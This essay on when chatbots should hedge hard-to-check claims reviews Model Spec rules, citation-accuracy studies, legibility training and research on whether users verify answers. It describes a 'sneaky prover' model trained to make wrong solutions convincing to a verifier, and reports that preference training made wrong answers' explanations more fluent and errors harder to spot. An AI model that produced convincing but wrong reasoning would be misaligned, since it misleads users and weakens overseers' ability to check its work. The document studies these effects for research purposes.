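In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig asked how people can rationally believe things for which they have no evidence of their own. He answered that a layperson can have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons, even though the layperson may not know the expert's reasons or understand them if told. Experts depend on each other in the same way. For example, the report of one particle physics experiment had 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone. Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes more rational to defer to an expert than to think the matter through for oneself.

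If that is right, telling users to check everything themselves is bad advice. A tenant who spends a weekend reading statutes might end up with a less accurate view of clause 14 than they started with. The tenant's belief then depends almost entirely on whether the chatbot is a good source, so a careless flat assertion does more harm to the tenant than to a housing lawyer who reads it alongside other evidence.

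Hardwig's argument supports accurate hedges more clearly than extra ones. His later paper, *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), lists what a reliable expert needs: truthfulness, competence, conscientious work and an accurate sense of the limits of their own knowledge. An expert who is 95% sure but sounds 70% sure misrepresents those limits to the layperson. In Claude's constitution, Anthropic similarly says that people can reasonably rely on a doctor or an encyclopedia they cannot verify, if the source is reliable and their trust responds to how reliable it is. Trust cannot respond properly to reliability if the source systematically understates its confidence.

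Economists have studied the same dependence in markets. They had distinguished qualities that buyers can inspect before a purchase, such as the colour of a coat, from qualities that buyers discover in use, such as the taste of a tinned soup. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence qualities, which buyers cannot judge in normal use and must pay extra to check. Their example was the removal of an appendix. The operation is worthwhile if the appendix is diseased, but the patient feels much the same afterwards either way. Goods and services with such qualities are now called credence goods, and car repairs are another common example.

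The tenant's claims fit this division fairly well. The tenant can check the end date in the lease before relying on it, and will find out whether the agency opens on Saturdays by turning up. The claim about the court is more like the appendix. If the tenant sublets the flat and the landlord never objects, the tenant will not learn whether a court would have enforced the ban, and would consider the chatbot's advice good even if it was wrong.

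The threshold formula deals with one claim at a time, so it leaves out what users learn from past errors. When errors come to light, even too late to prevent a loss, users learn to be more careful. Suppose each false claim on some subject has a 90% chance of eventually being exposed, and the user stops trusting the chatbot on that subject after the first exposure. The user will act on an average of 1.1 false claims before stopping. If the chance is 10%, the average is ten. The formula may therefore underestimate the long-run harm of hard-to-check errors.

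Credence goods also give sellers a motive to mislead. A mechanic who both diagnoses the fault and sells the repair can recommend unnecessary work, and the customer can't tell because the car runs well afterwards. Similarly, a chatbot's developer may gain if users prefer confident answers, and users cannot penalise false confidence that they never discover. A rule requiring more caution on hard-to-check claims could offset a bias towards overconfidence. The case for the rule is weaker if there is no such bias, since customers who can't check a fault themselves still want an honest mechanic to report it accurately rather than play it down.

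### OpenAI's rules on uncertainty

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec had rough counterparts to every term in the threshold formula except the catch rate. Its rule of thumb was to communicate uncertainty whenever doing so "would (or should) influence the user's behavior". This is close to d, since a hedge prevents a loss only if it changes what the user does. Models also had to consider their degree of uncertainty (1 − p) and the impact of incorrect information (L). The Model Spec ranked a confident right answer above a hedged right answer, which implies that H is greater than zero.

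OpenAI described "impact" as the potential consequences of relying on a wrong answer. This could be read to include the catch rate, since a user who spots the mistake does not rely on it. But the consequences OpenAI listed, from embarrassment to financial cost and serious physical harm, differ in severity rather than in how likely the user is to avoid them. The Spec also listed causes of uncertainty, such as gaps in the model's knowledge, outdated information, ambiguous requests, and private information that might make a definitive answer impossible. None of these is a case where the model has good evidence that the user cannot access.

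The words "or should" matter for users who can do little with a hedge. They require a model to give a warning that a sensible tenant would act on, even if the actual tenant is expected to ignore it. If only actual changes in behaviour counted, the model could leave that warning out. Neither version requires a hedge when the tenant has nothing useful to do differently.

In OpenAI's Model Spec, the example headed "Asking for information that is hard to verify" does not excuse the model from answering, although it looks at first like a rule based on how hard a claim is to check. The example concerns one company's reasons for buying another. OpenAI rejected an answer that stated the motive as fact. It also rejected one that called the matter speculation and offered no possible reasons, noting that this conflicted with the chain of command, the Spec's rules on following instructions.

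Yet the model could not verify the motive either, so a test of the checking-cost rule would need a different case. Suppose the buyer had explained its motive in a paywalled document that the model had read but the user could not access. The model would have strong grounds for confidence, but the user still could not check the claim. The original example does not settle whether the model should write "might" in that case. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the examples that OpenAI added in October 2026, arguing that many of them have overdetermined answers and so fail to teach the model what to do in difficult cases.

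Two other examples in the 2025 text come closer to a controlled comparison. Both are requests for an MD5 hash. OpenAI wanted the model to admit uncertainty about the hash of "gremlin", but the model could flatly state the hash of "hello", which appears in many programming tutorials. OpenAI even counted it as a minor fault to put "If I remember correctly" before the correct hash of "hello". The user could check either answer with the same short command, so the wording changed with the model's confidence while the effort of checking stayed the same. The text has no matching pair in which confidence stayed the same and the effort of checking changed.

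In one example, the user wants a poem in which every line has exactly 9 or 13 syllables, and the approved answer adds that the user "may want to double check". This hedge is useful because syllables are easy to count, which fits the objection that hedges may do the most good where users can act on them.

According to OpenAI's release notes, the 18 August 2026 revision of the Spec clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report, compares the 29 October revision with the August text. The changes it describes include a new principle on supporting human oversight, a new section on using context and the removal of most detailed style rules, but no new rule about when to hedge.

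One of the new rules does concern something users can rarely check. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model must not give unsupported explanations of what it has stored, deleted or forgotten. A user who asks a chatbot to forget a conversation has little way of confirming that it did. But the rule forbids unsupported claims, which would be wrong however easy or hard they were to check, and does not require extra hedging on supported ones.

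OpenAI's new values leave some room for a model to consider on its own how hard a claim is to check. Newsroom America summarises harm minimisation as including the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and a user's failure to notice an error is often foreseeable. OpenAI also wants models to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. A model could reasonably conclude from this that it should be more careful with the tenant's legal question than with the date, but it could just as reasonably conclude from the value of honesty that both claims deserve the same wording. Even a clear rule would not guarantee that models followed it, since OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

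Neither OpenAI's 2025 rules on uncertainty nor the passage on confidence in Anthropic's constitution states outright that a model should hedge more when a claim is harder for the user to check. OpenAI's rules come closer, because they already let the wording depend on how much a mistake would harm the user. Letting it also depend on the chance that the user would miss the mistake would be a small change to the text, but a model would then need a way to estimate that chance.

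## The case for making claims easier to check instead

The case for making claims easier to check is that a hedge only warns the user, while a source, a quotation, a worked step or a test helps the user check the claim. If the chatbot writes that a court "probably" would not enforce the subletting ban, the tenant knows to be careful but is no closer to finding out whether the claim is true. The tenant could start checking if the chatbot quoted the sentence of the housing statute it relied on and linked to the page.

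In the threshold formula, a hedge prevents a share d of uncaught losses, while a source raises the catch rate. Suppose the quotation raises the tenant's catch rate for the court claim from 10% to 50%, and the other numbers stay the same. The assertion threshold drops from about 0.96 to 0.92, so at 95% confidence the chatbot can state the claim without a hedge. The expected cost is then £2.50, compared with £4.25 for a hedge without the quotation. The quotation is worth including unless it takes up time and attention worth more than £1.75 to the tenant. The 50% is made up, and it assumes that the tenant reads the quotation, which many users might not.

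A source also leaves hedges free to report confidence alone, which avoids the mixed signal that extra hedging would send.

The most useful kind of help depends on which part of checking is hard. A link saves the user from searching. A quotation saves them from reading the whole document and can show them text behind a paywall, although they then have to trust that the chatbot copied it accurately. A worked step such as "12 months at £850 is £10,200" is easier to check than a bare total. For some claims, the user can run a test, such as a short command that confirms an MD5 hash.

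### Citation recall and citation precision

A chatbot with web search typically picks out relevant passages from the pages it finds, writes an answer from them, and attaches links to its sentences. Some systems write the answer first and then look for supporting sources. With either method, the cited page can be real and still not fully support the sentence.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) defines two measures of citation quality. Citation recall is the proportion of statements about the world that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the proportion of citations that support their statements. Suppose the chatbot answers the tenant in three sentences with five citations (the law here is made up).

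| Sentence | Citation | How much of the sentence it supports |
|---|---|---|
| "Your lease bans subletting." | The lease | All of it |
| | The letting agency's website | None of it |
| "A landlord must answer a request to sublet within 28 days and give reasons for refusing." | A statute | The 28 days |
| | A government guide | The reasons |
| "A court would not enforce the ban." | A report of a case about pets | None of it |

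Recall is 2/3, or about 67%, because only the first two sentences have full support. Precision is 3/5, or 60%. The lease counts because it supports its whole sentence. The statute and the guide each support only half of their shared sentence, but both count because together they support all of it.

A system could achieve high recall by citing every page on the web after every sentence, but its precision would be very low. Neither recall nor precision measures whether a claim is true. If the statute has changed since the chatbot's copy was made, the second sentence can be false even if its citations fully support it.

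*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) introduced GopherCite, an early system that backed its answers with quotations. GopherCite wrote each quotation in a special format so that a program could confirm that the words appeared verbatim in the source. People rated whether the quotation supported the answer, which the program could not check. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these ratings and used it to choose between candidate answers, train GopherCite further and decide when it should decline to answer.

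A year later, Liu and colleagues had people audit four commercial systems (Bing Chat, NeevaAI, perplexity.ai and YouChat). Citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence. Answers with more accurate citations tended to seem less helpful, with a correlation of −0.96. The researchers suspected that some systems copied or closely paraphrased web pages, which kept citations accurate but added irrelevant material. If so, training a chatbot only to seem helpful could make its citations worse.

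### How often citations support the claim

More recent measurements cover a wider range of systems. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) and *ReportBench* (2025) tested research assistants, which run many searches and write long reports with citations. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) examined the AI summaries Google shows with its search results. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) ran 14 models as research agents on the same set of questions.

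| Measured by | Systems | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Four search chatbots, 2023 | 74.5% of citations |
| *DeepResearch Bench* | Research assistants and chatbots with search, 2025 | 78% to 94% of citations |
| *ReportBench* | OpenAI and Gemini Deep Research, 2025 | 79% and 73% of cited statements |
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Google's AI summaries, 2026 | About 89% of claims |
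| Onweller and colleagues | 11 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, 2026 | 39% to 77% of citations |

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) gives the range for *DeepResearch Bench* in its review of earlier work. The Google figure is from a survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), which reports that about 11% of 98,020 claims had insufficient support.

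These figures don't form a trend, because the tasks and standards differ. Onweller and colleagues used a strict standard, under which their AI judge failed a citation if the source contradicted the claim, omitted it or left it uncertain. Their software also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so it may have checked some sentences against sources that weren't cited for them.

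A claim can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. In *ReportBench*, only 79% of OpenAI Deep Research's cited statements matched their sources, but web-connected models judged 96% of its uncited statements to be true. A reader who rejected every claim whose citation didn't support it would probably reject many true ones.

The failures that Onweller and colleagues found are hard to notice. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. A user who clicked would usually find a plausible page and have to read it closely to discover that it did not support the claim.

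More searching made the citations worse. When the researchers raised the limit on GPT-5.4's tool calls (searches and similar actions) from 2 to 150, the share of its citations that passed fell from 79% to 17%. Claude Opus 4.6's share fell from 80% to 58%. The links stayed almost as good. The researchers suggest that the models mixed up facts as they combined more sources. This complicates the earlier suggestion that a model could search for more evidence instead of hedging, because its confidence might improve while its citations get worse.

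*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces where such errors enter. AI research assistants often use one agent to extract material from web pages, another to write notes from it, and an "orchestrator" to assemble the report. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the mistake rate was 3.8% for verbatim snippets from a single page, 62.0% for summaries that combined several pages, and 70.8% for the notes.

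The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. About 31% of these were claims that its material did not support, and the rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out a source. Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator not to use uncited information and gave it raw snippets instead of the notes. Citation recall rose by 5%, and the quality of the reports did not fall. The study covered only 20 research tasks, and its AI judge chose the same label as people for 76% of a sample of 50 sentences, so the exact rates are uncertain. But the pattern suggests that quoting a source briefly is safer than paraphrasing notes that already paraphrase it.

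Frontier models still overstate their sources, at least on one difficult kind of question. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six systems, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied certain research questions. The questions came from 40 newly accepted papers, which Zyskind kept out of the search results. The systems claimed 43 times that a cited paper fully or nearly answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the same models checked the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims.

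The models could recognise most of these errors but had not done so while writing. In separate yes-or-no judgements, Astra correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers said this plainly, and most of the rest were hedged. Zyskind then built answers from each model's own judgement and its checks of the papers, which raised Astra's share of plain answers to 95%. Telling models to state their judgement first helped much less. Across the six systems, with every model reading the same papers, that instruction raised the share of plain answers from 52% to 63%, while the rebuilt answers reached 92%.

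This gives some support to the view that models should make claims easier to check. A developer could have the model check each citation against its claim before showing the answer, and drop or reword any claim that fails. This would take more computation, but users wouldn't each have to repeat the same check.

### Training models to write checkable solutions

Many answers have no source to cite because the model worked them out itself. The user then has to follow the reasoning. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, call reasoning legible if it is clear and easy to check. They trained models to write legible solutions to grade-school maths problems through a game with three roles:

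- The verifier, a small model, learns to give correct solutions higher scores than incorrect ones.
- The helpful prover, a larger model, earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing.
- The sneaky prover, which is the same large model with different instructions, earns reward for *incorrect* solutions that the verifier finds convincing.

In the version that worked best, the training software calculates V′ for each solution by subtracting the batch's average verifier score from the solution's score. If V′ is above zero, the reward is V′ for a solution that suits the prover's role and −V′ for one that does not. Otherwise, the reward is −1. For example, when a helpful prover's solution scores 0.8 above average, the reward is 0.8 if the solution is correct and −0.8 if it is incorrect. A correct solution that scores below average still gets −1.

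In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from the original model and the earlier provers, including the sneaky prover's deceptive ones, and then trained the provers against it. Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more steps to find errors that fooled the verifier.

Human contractors also had 45 seconds to judge each solution. When a model was trained only to get the right answer, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately and more slowly. The helpful prover's solutions stayed readable. By the end of training, the contractors judged them about as well as the model's solutions from before training, and more of them were correct. The game therefore mostly prevented a loss of legibility that ordinary training would have caused.

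The sneaky prover matters because a model's answer can be convincing without being easy to check. When the researchers rewarded a prover only for convincing the verifier, people's accuracy did not improve significantly, although that test was a pilot with design flaws.

Training for legibility reduced accuracy. The 2024 model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness, according to Kim and Lee (2026) in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. Researchers call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee avoided almost all of it by splitting the job between two models. A solver finds the answer, and a translator makes the solution easier to check while keeping the answer the same. The translator loses reward if it makes a wrong answer very convincing.

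On a maths test, the solver alone got 57.0% right and the pair got 56.9%, while Kim and Lee's version of the original game got 22.3%. But they used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check.

Both methods need training problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody can tell which prover is being sneaky. Grade-school maths has plenty of these problems. The tenant's question about the court has no answer key, so a developer would have to hope that habits learned on maths carry over to law, which Kirchner and colleagues did not test.

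### Whether an explanation exposes errors

A clear explanation helps only if it makes a wrong answer look wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* measures this by having raters judge answers under two conditions. In one, they see only the question and the answer. In the other, they also see the model's explanation. The researchers divide the answers into four groups, according to whether each answer is right and whether the judgement without the explanation was correct. They then calculate the share of correct judgements *with* the explanation in each group and average the four shares:

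error verifiability = ¼ (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄).

Weighting the four groups equally keeps a rater from scoring well by accepting everything. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts every answer is also right 90% of the time but catches no errors. On this measure, that rater scores 0 on both groups of wrong answers and 1 on both groups of right ones, for an average of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

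The table shows scores on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The first two columns of scores are from Tulu 3.1, a small open model, before and after preference training, which teaches a model to write answers that raters prefer. The last column is from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model.

| Answer | Judgement without the explanation | Tulu before preference training | Tulu after | DeepSeek-V3 |
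|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Accepted | 0.717 | 0.602 | 0.073 |
| Wrong | Rejected | 0.872 | 0.824 | 0.263 |
| Right | Rejected | 0.872 | 0.889 | 0.950 |
| Right | Accepted | 0.955 | 0.977 | 0.991 |
| Average | | 0.854 | 0.823 | 0.569 |

The fall from 0.717 to 0.602 is among wrong answers that looked right without an explanation, the group where an explanation can help most. The researchers think preference training made the explanations of wrong answers more fluent and so removed clues to the errors. Tulu's accuracy rose from 66% to 82% at the same stage, but its remaining mistakes were harder to spot.

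The size of that fall is uncertain. The final version of the same Tulu model scores 0.656 for this group in one of the paper's comparisons and 0.506 in another, a gap larger than the fall itself. The direction is more consistent, since the score fell in six of the eight combinations of model and test that the researchers tracked. Average error verifiability still rose in six of the eight, mainly because the explanations led raters to accept more right answers that they had rejected. Preference training seems to have made raters more willing to accept answers in general.

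The most accurate models often had the lowest error verifiability. On GSM8K, four models with accuracies of 93% to 98% scored between 0.569 and 0.653, while three with accuracies of 75% to 88% scored between 0.760 and 0.804. This may be partly because strong models make few mistakes, and make them on harder problems that raters also struggle with. But on a harder maths test, Llama 4 Maverick was right 90% of the time and had the highest error verifiability of the seven models, at 0.833.

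All these scores come from AI raters. To see whether people judge similarly, the researchers asked 19 undergraduates to judge answers to 40 competition-style maths problems, ten from each of the four groups. Each student was asked to judge eight answers alone and eight with explanations, without using paper or a calculator. The students were right 83.6% of the time without explanations and 80.9% with them. The difference is small, and the study collected fewer than 300 judgements, but there was no sign that the explanations helped. For AI raters that had to answer without reasoning first, explanations raised accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%.

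The AI raters' verdicts agreed moderately with the students' both when they could reason about the bare answers (kappa = 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and when they saw the explanations (0.50). This agreement is reasonable support for using AI raters, but the fall from 0.717 to 0.602 was measured in AI raters, and people might have reacted differently.

### Why calibrated wording did not help

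The same paper tests whether hedges help raters tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers ranked the answers of three small models by confidence, using three measures, and rewrote the least confident ones to sound uncertain. They varied the share of rewritten answers from none to all. If confidence-based hedges helped, error verifiability should have peaked in between, where only the doubtful answers were hedged.

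It was usually highest at one of the extremes, most often when the model hedged every answer, and the gain was typically below 0.02. The models often failed to detect their own errors, so hedging selectively was no better than hedging every answer. This is a problem for anyone who wants hedges to reflect only confidence, at least for models like these, and hedging more on hard-to-check claims would not solve it. A model that detected its errors better might produce a different result.

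Rewriting explanations as numbered steps, in a more professional style, or in simpler language did not work reliably either. On GSM8K, each change lowered error verifiability for every model, by up to 0.080.

Two methods did work, and both added information. For maths, "reflect-and-rephrase" has a model compare an answer with several other attempts at the same problem, then rewrite the explanation to point out where they disagree. This raised error verifiability by 0.024 to 0.083. It didn't work consistently on factual questions, and it lowered one model's score by 0.069. For factual questions, "oracle-rephrase" splits the explanation into separate claims, has a stronger model check each one, and adds a visible note beside any that fail. This raised scores by 0.026 to 0.086.

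These gains are modest. In the best case for oracle-rephrase, raters caught 51% of the wrong answers that had looked right, up from 29%. And a developer with access to a stronger model would normally just use that model to answer the question. The method is more useful as evidence that readers need new facts, which a real product could get from a search or a database.

Both methods also produce a kind of hedge that shows readers where an error may be. "The second step may be wrong, because another attempt got 42" is more useful than "the answer may be wrong", which gives them nothing specific to check. The chatbot could do the same for the tenant by saying, "This depends on whether clause 14 covers lodgers, which the lease does not define." Hedges like these express doubt and make the claim easier to check, so a system does not always have to choose between hedging and helping.

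### Claims with no cheap check

Some claims stay hard to check whatever the model adds. If the chatbot predicts that rents in the area will rise next year, it can cite recent figures and explain its reasoning, but the tenant cannot find out whether it is right until next year. Judgements are also hard to check, since the tenant can look up what nearby flats cost but no source will settle whether a higher rent is fair for a quieter street. The claim about the court is partly a prediction and partly a judgement, because it predicts how a judge would weigh the arguments. A quotation from the statute would show the tenant the wording of the law but not how the judge would decide, so the assumption that it would raise the catch rate to 50% was probably generous.

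No page can prove a negative claim such as "No court has ruled on a clause like this". The chatbot can list where it searched, but the tenant would have to repeat the search or know the field to notice a gap. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) report encountering this problem when they built a tool for food scientists to check AI answers. They identify three places where an answer based on retrieved facts can fail: the answer may not match the facts, the search may have retrieved the wrong facts, or the database may be wrong or incomplete.

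Lee and colleagues gave users much better ways to trace an answer back to its evidence than their earlier, simpler interface had. But they concluded from a study with six researchers that nobody could verify information missing from both the retrieved material and the user's own knowledge. In one case from the earlier interface, a user asked why spinach was good for gout, and the system never looked up spinach. The only sign of this was a missing row in a table of search terms.

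Claims a model makes about itself are even harder for users to check. If a chatbot tells the tenant, "I did not use your earlier conversations to write this", the tenant cannot see what text the model received, and asking again only produces another statement from the same model. The company could make the claim checkable by publishing a record of what went into each answer, but the model can't do so by rewording the claim or finding a better source. A policy of making claims easier to check therefore doesn't settle how firmly the model should state this one.

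## Whether people check, and what makes them do it

Hedging more on hard-to-check claims makes sense only if users catch fewer errors in them than in easy-to-check claims, and a link to a source helps only the users who open it. Both policies therefore depend on when people check. People probably skip checks that take a lot of effort, but they also skip many easy ones.

### The cost-benefit account

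On the cost-benefit account, a user checks a claim when the loss they expect from trusting it is greater than the cost of checking it:

q × L > c.

Here q is the user's estimate of the chance that the claim is false, L is the loss from acting on a false claim, and c is the burden of checking, in the same units as L.

Suppose the tenant would lose £100 by acting on a false claim. If the chatbot states the claim without a hedge, the tenant thinks there is a 5% chance that it is false and expects to lose £5. A hedge raises the tenant's estimate to 15% and the expected loss to £15.

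| Check | Cost | After a flat claim | After a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at the lease | £1 | Checks | Checks |
| Spend an hour on hold to a housing charity | £10 | Does not check | Checks |
| Pay for a short legal consultation | £30 | Does not check | Does not check |

The hedge changes the tenant's decision only when the check costs between £5 and £15. If the loss were £1,000, that range would be £50 to £150, and the tenant would make all three checks without a hedge. So hedging can prompt people to check claims that are moderately difficult to verify, but above a certain cost it helps only those who have a safer option that needs no check, such as asking the landlord for permission.

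The account slightly overstates how much hedges help, because it assumes that checking always exposes the error. If the charity's adviser would spot only half of such errors, the call is worth £7.50 to a tenant who has read the hedge, so they won't make it. Whether users check also depends on how often they believe the chatbot is wrong, and that belief may be far from the truth. A tenant who thinks it is wrong once in 200 claims expects to lose only 50p by not checking, so they would not even look at the lease.

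*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this account in five experiments with 731 people. Earlier studies had mostly found that explanations did not stop people from accepting wrong AI answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that this was because the explanations saved people too little effort. In one earlier task, for example, reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage and answering the question unaided. In the new experiments, people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

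| Experiment | People | What the researchers varied or measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Difficulty of the maze | Explanations reduced overreliance on hard mazes but not on easy ones |
| 2 and 3 | 340 and 286 | Effort needed to follow the explanation | The easier the explanation, the more it reduced overreliance |
| 4 | 114 | Payment for a right answer | Higher payment reduced overreliance |
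| 5 | 76 | How much money an explanation was worth to people | Easy explanations were worth more, as were explanations of hard mazes |

(The group sizes add up to more than 731, presumably because some people count towards more than one experiment.)

These results fit the account well, since people checked more when checking took less effort and when they had more to gain. But everything they needed was on the screen, so the checks differed only in effort. Checking a legal claim can also take money, access and expertise, and a tenant may not know where to start.

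### Checking in conversations and at work

In real conversations, users question a minority of the chatbot answers that contain a checkable claim or recommendation. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, used a language model to classify 368,644 replies to such answers. Users asked for support, as in "What is your source?", or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the replies, and carried on without doing either in the rest.

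Users were only slightly more likely to ask for support after an answer with hedging language. The ratio of users who asked for support to users who carried on was 10% higher than after an answer without it. This correlation could overstate the effect of hedging if chatbots hedge more on answers that already look doubtful. It could also understate the effect, because the word lists used to detect hedges were right in only 72% of the roughly 20 examples that a person reviewed.

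How often users questioned answers also varied with the task. Biswas and Lin picked out the 10% of longer conversations in which users questioned the largest share of answers. These made up 14.0% of conversations that began with a request for technical help, but only 5.2% of those about writing. One possible reason is that a user who runs a faulty command often finds out at once that it doesn't work.

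The transcripts do not show whether users opened links or searched elsewhere, so some who carried on may have checked privately. But asking "Are you sure?" is about the easiest check a user can make, and also one of the weakest, because the same system answers. Better checks were often harder, since about 32% of the answers referred to research, experts or some other authority but only 1.33% contained a web address. The saved transcripts may have lost some links.

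Researchers who program with AI also tend to rely on quick checks. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 researchers' accounts of how they had used an AI tool for one recent task and decided whether its output was acceptable. Of these accounts, 52.8% mentioned running the code, but only 3% mentioned automated tests and 2% mentioned review by another person. Running a script exposes crashes but can miss other errors, such as dropping half the data.

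The researchers' confidence in their own checking was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves than to the methods they reported, which were not reliably related to it. A user who says they have checked an answer may therefore have checked it much less thoroughly than they think.

### How often people open cited sources

Opening a cited source takes seconds, but people rarely do it. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked on a source cited in Google's AI summary on about 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. They clicked on an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits and on 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

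People who are trying to judge accuracy click on references more, but still not much. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to assess answers from nine chatbots. The students' click rate on references was highest for ChatGPT, at about 12%. A different layout may not help, since *Seeing to Think* (2026) reports that people opened a source's full text less than once per round under every layout tested.

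People report clicking far more often than this. A third of those who had seen AI answers in search results told the Reuters Institute in 2025 that they always or often clicked the links. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* puts the figure at 42% for people who use chatbots for news. The gap between 1% and 42% is wide enough to make surveys a poor guide to how often users catch errors, though news readers may be more careful than people doing ordinary searches. People also click for reasons other than checking. According to The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low*, 44% of chatbot users who click through do so to verify facts.

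Skipping the source is often sensible when a wrong answer would do little harm, as with the year a film came out. But if only one tenant in ten opened a link, adding it would raise tenants' catch rate for the court claim from 10% to 20% at most, well short of the 50% assumed earlier for a quotation and a link together. A quotation in the answer is probably more useful than a link, because the tenant sees it without clicking.

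Distrust doesn't always lead to checking. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) describes a UK survey in which about a third of people saw no need to click through if they completely trusted the source, and about a third saw no need if they completely distrusted it. The cost-benefit account can explain both. People who completely trust the source see no chance of error, and people who completely distrust it won't act on the answer, so an error wouldn't harm them. A very strong hedge could therefore lead a user to discard a claim instead of checking it.

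### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

When people can't tell whether an answer is right, they can still decline to rely on it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied this in five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in *Momo*, and could always say they did not know. Some could also see answers from an AI model that was nearly always wrong about these details.

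In some groups, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for "I don't know". The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (AI answer appeared automatically) | No | 35% | 1% |
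| 4 (AI answer appeared automatically) | Yes | 39% | 7% |

When no money was at stake, people with AI got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Some people with AI must have given up their own right answer for the AI's wrong one. In the second experiment, the only one that measured confidence, people with AI rated theirs at 76 out of 100 on average, compared with 30 for people without it.

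Money made people somewhat more careful. In the third experiment, it reduced how often they asked for the AI's answer from 5.3 to 4.5 times out of six, and raised their share of right answers from 11% to 16%. But they still got about 76% of the questions wrong, losing an average of 6 cents per question. People without AI lost only about half a cent per question, mainly because they often said "I don't know".

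In the cost-benefit account, the payments raised L, and people responded in the expected direction, but the AI's answers seem to have lowered q too much for a small payment to offset. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone looked up the answers elsewhere, so the results show how readily people accept an answer but not how often they check one. They also chose questions that the AI would get wrong. Following its advice would have been much more reasonable if it had usually been right.

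### Cheaper and more expensive checks

A verification button makes checking easier than a link does, because the user doesn't have to read another page. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar had a chatbot give 477 people false health information. One false claim was that ginger could be more effective than chemotherapy. Some people saw a small warning icon, some had to click a verification button before continuing, some could choose whether to click it, and some had neither the icon nor the button.

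Nearly half of the people who had a choice clicked the button. The rest skipped a one-click check on a health question, even though participants thought they were helping to test a new health assistant, which may have made them more careful than usual. Seeing the icon alone did not lower trust in the chatbot, which fell only among people who clicked. Those who chose to click may have been more sceptical from the start, so the optional button's own effect is uncertain.

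Checking is harder where connections are unreliable, mobile data is expensive, and local reference sources are scarce. *Alignment Debt* lists these obstacles, along with paywalls, and reports a survey of 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria. Among people who had found AI answers unreliable, locally irrelevant or poorly supported, 91.5% said they verified answers, compared with 80.8% of the others. Problems with connections, data costs and devices had little or no association with whether people verified.

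This suggests that expecting errors matters more than the difficulty of checking, but the survey isn't conclusive. Its percentages count anyone who said they verified at all, so they could hide a large difference in how often people did it. The obstacles also make it hard for a chatbot to estimate the difficulty of checking from the claim alone. A claim about Kenyan tenancy law may take a minute to check in an office in Nairobi, and much longer on a phone with a poor signal.

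### Fabricated legal citations

Fabricated legal citations are easy to check, and the people who file them often have a lot to lose. In 2023, a New York judge penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) explains that anyone can now use a free online tool to see whether a cited case exists.

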